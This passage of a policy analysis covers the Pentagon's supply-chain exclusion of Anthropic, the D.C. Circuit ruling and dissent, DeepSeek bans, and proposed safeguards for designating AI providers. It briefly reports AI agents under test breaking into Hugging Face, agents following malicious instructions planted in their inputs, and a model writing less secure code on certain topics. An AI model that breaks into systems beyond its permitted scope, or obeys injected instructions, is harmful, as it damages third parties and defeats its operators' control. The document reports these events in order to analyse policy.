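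The majority gave the Pentagon considerable deference. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion in April, it compared the financial risk to one company with the danger of judges managing military AI purchases during a war. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth's judgement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In September they held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job.

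They applied the same deference to the requirement to consider less intrusive measures. They reasoned that examining every contractor's use of Claude would have caused "delay, expense, and uncertainty", so Hegseth could choose a "clean break" instead. This lowers the requirement considerably, because a narrower measure nearly always takes more work than a complete ban, and an official could use the same reason to reject almost any alternative.

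The Pentagon had relied on FASCSA's urgency exception to exclude Anthropic before hearing from it. Anthropic argued that there was no genuine emergency. The majority held that any mistake was harmless under the statute because the Pentagon sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to change his decision. The majority also rejected the constitutional due process claim, holding that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic first and hear from it afterwards.

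That makes it easy for the government to cure a lack of notice. Hegseth had publicly written "This decision is final" before he made the formal determinations, so he was unlikely to change his mind three months later. An earlier hearing might not have persuaded him either, but it would have required the Pentagon to answer Anthropic's technical evidence before customers and agencies acted on the label. The same court had taken a stricter view of notice in Hesai's case, but the majority could distinguish Anthropic's case because Anthropic had already replied and lost.

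The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety. But it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

The difference in statutes cannot fully explain the courts' disagreement, because free speech has the same constitutional protection under both. The courts disagreed partly because Judge Lin was also reviewing the February statements, which contained insults and much wider bans. But both courts considered Michael's memo, which cited Anthropic's contract terms as well as its behaviour in the press. The refusal clearly mattered to the Pentagon, but it is less clear whether a private refusal would have led to the same response.

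### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. The word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as covering only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress had not aimed the law at a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

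The text gives the majority some support. Congress wrote "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "manipulate", and it used "any person" where section 3252 has "an adversary". But judges often interpret the last item in a list in light of the others, and this list begins with sabotage. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while statements from Congress point to different threats.

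Henderson's reading also avoids an odd result of the majority's definition, under which a software company might count as a supply chain risk just for blocking extra users when a customer has paid for only 100. Blocking them changes how the product operates and denies access to it. The secretary would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security, but the court's deference makes this a weak safeguard.

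### Reactions from industry and former officials

Technology trade associations supported Anthropic in both courts, including through TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026). In California, they said that companies had terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and that members did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude. Such products are a practical problem even under the narrower formal orders, because a contractor may not be able to tell which lines of code Claude wrote years ago.

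After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious company might do so because it is easier than keeping Claude out of its Pentagon work alone. The exclusion could then reduce Anthropic's private business much as Hegseth's unlawful ban would have. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the trade association CCIA called the decision troubling and warned of uncertainty for contractors.

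Former defence secretary Leon Panetta, former heads of the military services, retired senior officers and 149 former judges joined briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, also did so in a personal capacity. In California, 38 people working in AI said the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers openly.

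### The petition for rehearing

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. The company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions and with the California judgment. The D.C. majority had said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under section 3252's narrower definition, so the two rulings conflict more directly over speech and due process.

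The court had not decided by 20 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear an appeal.

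The government appealed Judge Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August judgment. Even if Anthropic's victory in California stands, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude unless a court overturns the FASCSA determination or the Pentagon withdraws it.

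## Could designation be applied to other frontier AI providers?

Governments can already designate other frontier AI providers, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models and supply them to others. In 2026 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese provider. A government might exclude a provider because a foreign state can control it, because it refuses the government's terms, because its models are unsafe or insecure, or because too many services depend on it. Most designation powers fit foreign control best:

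| Ground | FASCSA (United States) | 2021 Act (Britain, telecoms only) | CSA2 (EU proposal) | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign control | Yes, as with DeepSeek | Yes, as with Huawei | Yes, its main purpose | Keeping data away from the supplier |
| Refusal of terms | Yes, on the D.C. Circuit's reading | Only if national security requires it | Probably not | Contract terms, or another supplier |
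| Unsafe or insecure models | Possibly | Yes, if national security requires it | No, because other EU laws cover flaws | Limits on a particular model |
| Excessive dependence | No | Not by itself | No ban, but possibly an order to diversify | Supervision and a second supplier |

### Restrictions on Chinese models

DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with a cheap model that rivalled leading American ones. Within weeks, Italy's data protection authority blocked its app over privacy, and Taiwan and Australia barred it from government systems. South Korea stopped new downloads for about two months. Texas became the first US state to ban DeepSeek from government devices, and New York and Virginia soon followed. These state bans do not apply to residents' own phones.

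Congress restricted the use of DeepSeek in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, describes restrictions on AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* covers a ban on DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' systems.

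The defence restrictions extend beyond DeepSeek's own app. According to Freshfields, they can cover AI that High Flyer supported, companies it indirectly owns 20% of, and any "successor AI". Suppliers far down the chain may also have to certify compliance, and a false certificate could lead to a fraud claim under the False Claims Act. The act containing the restrictions also defines a wider group of AI companies that includes those on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, to that list in June 2026, so defence contractors have good reason to check whether they use Qwen as well.

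Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the civilian order under FASCSA. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates his letter to 26 June, while Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives a release date of 24 July. The order became public in October. It applies to 102 agencies, according to *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026), and requires them to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove any they have. It also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology, but does not apply to national security systems.

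An agency that needed DeepSeek for critical work, for example, could request an exception within 60 days. If that period began on 24 July, it ended four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register.

Mullin's main concern was that DeepSeek stores data in China, where the authorities can demand access to it. This is a strong reason to keep officials off DeepSeek's app and website, but a weak reason to ban a copy of the model that an agency runs on its own servers, because that copy need not send anything to China. Mullin wrote of the models themselves only that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Johnson also points out that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American AI companies.

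The order may have changed little in practice. Some agencies had already blocked DeepSeek, and there was no public record of any agency using it in operational systems.

Other Chinese providers have faced accusations without a comparable civilian order. In September 2026, three US agencies said that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (small units of text) from American models. The agencies called this malicious distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. If true, the accusation might justify a trade penalty, but it does not show that the resulting models endanger their users. Bot Mutiny notes that the DeepSeek order does not cite the accusation.

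Congress has also considered a general rule. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would have the FASCSA council list AI from countries such as China and would bar agencies from using it, with some exceptions. The bill does not appear to have become law.

More recent proposals concern the Pentagon's suppliers in general. In October, Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill would have the defence secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes provisions on AI incident reporting and competition in AI procurement in the House and Senate drafts of the 2027 defence act. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, but it was not yet law.

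### Refusing a customer's terms

The Anthropic case shows that a US agency can exclude a supplier for rejecting a contract term, at least while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands. Every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so OpenAI and Google also seem to meet the court's definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon has accepted their terms so far, but either company may later object to a new use.

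Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. That would make it harder for Congress and voters to learn which military uses of AI worry the people who build it. CCIA's *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026) warns that investors may also hesitate if the government can penalise a company after a disagreement.

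A government can usually settle the matter in the contract. A new General Services Administration (GSA) clause for purchases of language models took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the agency issued the clause before formal rulemaking. The clause generally takes precedence over a supplier's conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A company that cannot accept the clause can turn down the contract, and the agency can buy from someone else.

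Exclusion adds protection if the agency fears that the model will reach it through a subcontractor, or that the supplier will secretly break its contract. An agency that claims the supplier will secretly break its contract should have evidence.

### Would the Hugging Face break-in meet a statutory test?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Most of the American powers would not suit an agency that wanted to exclude OpenAI over the break-in. The Commerce Department's power requires a tie to a foreign adversary, and the Covered List concerns communications equipment and services. Section 3252 requires a risk from "an adversary", which, on Judge Lin's reading, excludes a company whose test went wrong.

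FASCSA's section 4713 is the closest fit because it refers to "any person", and the D.C. Circuit does not require a bad motive. But the risk must be to a product that the agency buys. The break-in harmed another company's systems, so the agency would have to explain why OpenAI's models might do something similar in its own systems. It could reasonably argue this if it planned to give OpenAI's agents access to its files and passwords. Its argument would be much weaker for a chatbot that can only answer questions.

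Under Judge Henderson's narrower reading, the government probably could not exclude OpenAI, since nobody has shown that the company intended to subvert a customer's systems. The definition might apply more easily to Hugging Face. If intruders could have altered models that an agency downloads from the platform, those downloads are a supply chain risk, even though Hugging Face was the victim. A sensible agency would check the files instead of excluding the platform.

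Even if the definition covers OpenAI, the agency would have to decide that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. It could, for example, keep OpenAI's agents off the internet, limit their permissions or require a person to approve each sensitive action. No agency is publicly known to have excluded OpenAI because of the break-in.

Security weaknesses are easier to test for than foreign influence. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested how often AI agents followed malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents using leading American models. DeepSeek has since released newer models, so an agency relying on that result would need to repeat the test.

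Laws on the release of models deal with this problem more directly. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model under the EU's AI Act. Such a measure can affect every customer while leaving the company's safer models on sale. A procurement exclusion can cover all of a company's models, but private customers can still use them. If a model is dangerous, it makes more sense to restrict that version, and the government can lift the restriction once the developer fixes the problem. The United States has no federal law that requires approval before a company releases a model.

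### What an agency has to remove

An agency can cancel its own access to a model in minutes, since there is no equipment to take down from masts. Finding every program that uses the model may take much longer.

Suppose a civilian agency uses one company's model to process grant applications. Staff ask the company's chatbot questions, and the agency's sorting program reaches the same model through a cloud company. A contractor also supplies fraud-checking software that sends documents to the model through the contractor's own account. The homeland security secretary then issues an order with the same wording as the DeepSeek order:

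| Use of the model | Does the order reach it? | How the agency could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use the company's chatbot | Yes | User accounts, invoices and network traffic |
| The sorting program uses it through a cloud company | Yes | Program settings and detailed cloud bills |
| The contractor's fraud software uses it | Yes, as a third-party product | By asking the contractor |
| The contractor's programmers use it to write that software | Probably, because FASCSA clauses cover work on the contract | From the contractor's records, if it keeps any |
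| The contractor uses it for unrelated private customers | No | No need to find it |

The model is hard to find in the fraud software because the agency can see only its network traffic to the contractor. The contractor may not know about the model either, if its software relies on a translation service that uses it. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) also identifies third-party uses as a major tracking problem.

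The GSA clause should help with some of this. It requires contractors to report material violations within 72 hours and to pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or run a language model handling government data. But the clause does not apply if the contractor uses the model only in its internal systems, so the agency would learn little about the programmers' use.

If the defence secretary had instead excluded the company under section 4713, as he did with Anthropic, this civilian agency could continue all of these uses. The contractor would have to keep the model out of its Pentagon work, which could be difficult if it sells the same fraud software to both departments.

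### Retesting after a switch

A new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the agency has to rewrite and test them. Some programs also convert documents into lists of numbers so that staff can search by meaning. Each company's model produces different numbers, so the agency would have to convert every document again.

A new model can have a better average score and still make serious new mistakes. Suppose the old model handles 950 of 1,000 test applications correctly and the new one handles 960. The new model might correct 40 of the old errors but make 30 mistakes on applications that the old model got right. If most of those 30 applications were handwritten, the agency would be treating people who apply by hand worse than before. It therefore needs to compare the results case by case and check whether the new model refuses any lawful requests that staff need to make.

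The Pentagon ordered the removal of Claude long before it was required to have a standard framework for assessing AI models. Congress gave it until June 2027 to finish that framework and until January 2028 to assess its major systems, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The definition of a major system excludes those with fewer than 500 users a year, which could include some of the most sensitive. Pentagon officials may have tested Claude's replacements carefully anyway, but the public has no results to compare.

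### Models that nobody can recall

DeepSeek releases its main models as open-weight models, which means it publishes their parameters (the numbers learned in training) so that anyone can download and run them. A government order can require agencies to delete their copies, but neither the government nor DeepSeek can recall the copies that other people hold.

Once an agency has its own copy of a model, the developer cannot read its prompts, change the model or switch it off, which removes part of the usual concern about suppliers. The remaining danger is harmful behaviour already in the model, which testers may miss. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that one DeepSeek model wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned topics sensitive to the Chinese government. For requests that mentioned Tibet, the rate rose from 19% to about 27%. CrowdStrike did not conclude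 that DeepSeek had intended this, and the behaviour may be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

Modified copies are harder to identify. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to remove Chinese censorship. DeepSeek has also published models made by further training Meta's Llama. The civilian order would probably cover both, but an agency that searched only for exact copies of DeepSeek's files would miss Perplexity's version. Suppliers should therefore have to disclose which model they started from as well as the finished product's name.

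The GSA clause may leave a gap. Contractors need not pass its requirements on origin and foreign control down to subcontractors for certain open-source components and "fully open" models. A model counts as fully open only if its training data and code are public too, so DeepSeek's models would probably not qualify. A subcontractor could still misunderstand the distinction, since people often call both kinds of model "open source".

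A more proportionate rule would ban DeepSeek's online service and let agencies apply to run tested copies on isolated computers. The current order allows something similar only as an exception. Critics could object that no test can find every hidden behaviour, and that agencies have little need for DeepSeek when other models are available. These objections are persuasive for sensitive work but less so for a researcher studying Chinese AI.

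### How concentrated are AI providers?

In December 2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so an independent estimate would be better. If four companies shared the remaining 12% equally, the HHI would be about 2,800, well above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

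Excluding Anthropic and dividing its sales proportionally among the remaining providers would give OpenAI 45% of the market and Google 35%, and the index would rise to 3,350. Excluding OpenAI instead would raise it to about 3,900, because Anthropic would then have more than half the market. By this measure, removing DeepSeek alone would change little for American businesses, which spent very little on Chinese models. A ban on all Chinese models would matter more to organisations that want to run a capable model on their own computers.

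These shares are a year old and may be out of date. Menlo estimated that Anthropic had only 12% in 2023, when OpenAI had 50%. Mobile operators change suppliers much more slowly than AI customers do, so market concentration may be a less lasting problem in AI than in radio equipment.

A particular customer may have fewer choices than the market figures suggest. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so excluding Anthropic left it with three of these suppliers. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to prepare for rapid use of the most advanced models "from multiple vendors", according to Basumallik and colleagues. The exclusion makes that goal harder to achieve.

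Counting suppliers can also make an agency seem less dependent on a single company than it is. An agency might buy a search tool and a writing assistant from different companies that both use the same model. It might also use two companies' models through one cloud provider and lose access to both if that provider has an outage.

### Could EU rules reach American providers?

Europe depends heavily on American technology companies. Synergy Research Group estimated in July 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of the European cloud market and European companies about 15%. Many European businesses also use American AI models through these companies' clouds. Mistral, a French company, is the best-known European alternative to those models.

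Washington could put pressure on these suppliers, as it did when Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after US sanctions. Microsoft said it had not stopped its services to the court, but the case still increased European concern that American companies could withdraw their services.

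CSA2 could in principle apply to an American provider. But the United States was a much less likely target than China for country designation, which member states have reportedly agreed to drop. A ban on an individual American company would require exceptional circumstances. An order to diversify seems more plausible, because the Commission could tell a hospital group or power company to depend less on one AI model without calling its developer high-risk.

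The EU's sovereignty plans may affect American companies sooner. The European Commission intends its planned Cloud and AI Development Act to ensure that highly critical public-sector uses run on secure, EU-based computing services. Amazon could comply with data centres in Germany if "EU-based" refers only to the location of the servers, but not if it also requires European ownership. Even under an ownership requirement, a European cloud company might be able to run an American open-weight model.

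The Commission also expects to resume work on a certificate for cloud services and to address sovereignty through the planned act and CSA2. An early draft of the certificate would have barred foreign-controlled companies from its highest level, but a later draft removed that restriction. Restoring it would disadvantage American cloud providers without a finding against any of them. It could also leave public bodies with weaker AI models, so governments should reserve such a rule for services that would be dangerous to lose.

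### AI companies under financial supervision

Financial supervisors have not yet designated a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, but the first EU and British designations include Google and Microsoft, which sell AI models through their clouds. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the government to designate the AI and cloud providers that matter most to finance.

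An AI developer could qualify for designation if many large banks used its model for important work, such as detecting fraud, and could not replace it quickly. Supervisors may have trouble seeing this dependence in banks' registers, since a bank that uses Claude through Amazon has its contract with Amazon. They should ask banks which model each critical service uses and how long a tested replacement would take. The developer probably needs direct supervision if several banks say six months, but may not if the answer is a few days.

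Supervision, unlike exclusion, would be a good response to excessive dependence on a provider. Regulators could require developers to give warning before retiring a model, report serious failures and release new versions gradually.

### Safeguards for designating AI providers

After the Anthropic ruling, CCIA called for "discretion and proper procedure" in supply chain designations. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to ensure the Pentagon applies procurement standards to AI developers "uniformly and transparently, not reactively". Published criteria would be a good start. A designation should also state whether the government is acting because of foreign control, a refusal, a safety problem or dependence, since each requires different evidence. This would prevent the Pentagon from switching its justification from a contract dispute to fear of sabotage.

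Governments can publish their criteria for designation. The EU published detailed criteria in its January proposal, and Britain's are in an Act of Parliament. Officials may object that clear criteria help a hostile company hide its ownership or prepare for tests, but that risk only justifies keeping some of the evidence secret.

An independent body should also check the factual claims. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon's own negotiator wrote the risk assessment. Technical experts outside the purchasing department could have examined whether Anthropic was able to alter Claude after delivery. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the right skills, but it belongs to the Commerce Department and might face political pressure. Its findings would be more credible if an inspector general or a court could review how it reached them.

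Independent review takes time, so agencies could keep the power to act immediately for, say, 90 days. To extend the action beyond that, they would need an independent finding on the technical claims. They would also need a separate intelligence assessment of any foreign influence, because testers cannot tell whether China will pressure a company next year.

Proportionality matters more for AI models than for base stations, because an agency can restrict one model, one version or one kind of use. It could ban the use of a model to control weapons but still let staff summarise public documents with it. The Pentagon's objection that examining every use takes too long would be less convincing if contractors already had to list the models in their products. A list would also make a full ban easier to enforce when one is necessary.

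Designations should expire as well. Section 4713 requires a yearly review, but an agency can continue an exclusion without new evidence. AI companies release new models several times a year, so a safety finding should lapse after 12 months unless testers confirm that the current model has the same problem. An exclusion for refusing a contract term should end when the company accepts the term or the agency no longer needs it.

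Letting exclusions expire has drawbacks. An agency that has just paid to replace a model will not want to reconsider every year, and a hostile supplier might wait out the exclusion. Exclusions for foreign control could reasonably last longer, perhaps three years, because a company's ownership and its home country's laws change slowly. When an exclusion ended, the company could compete for the next contract, but no one would be obliged to buy its product.
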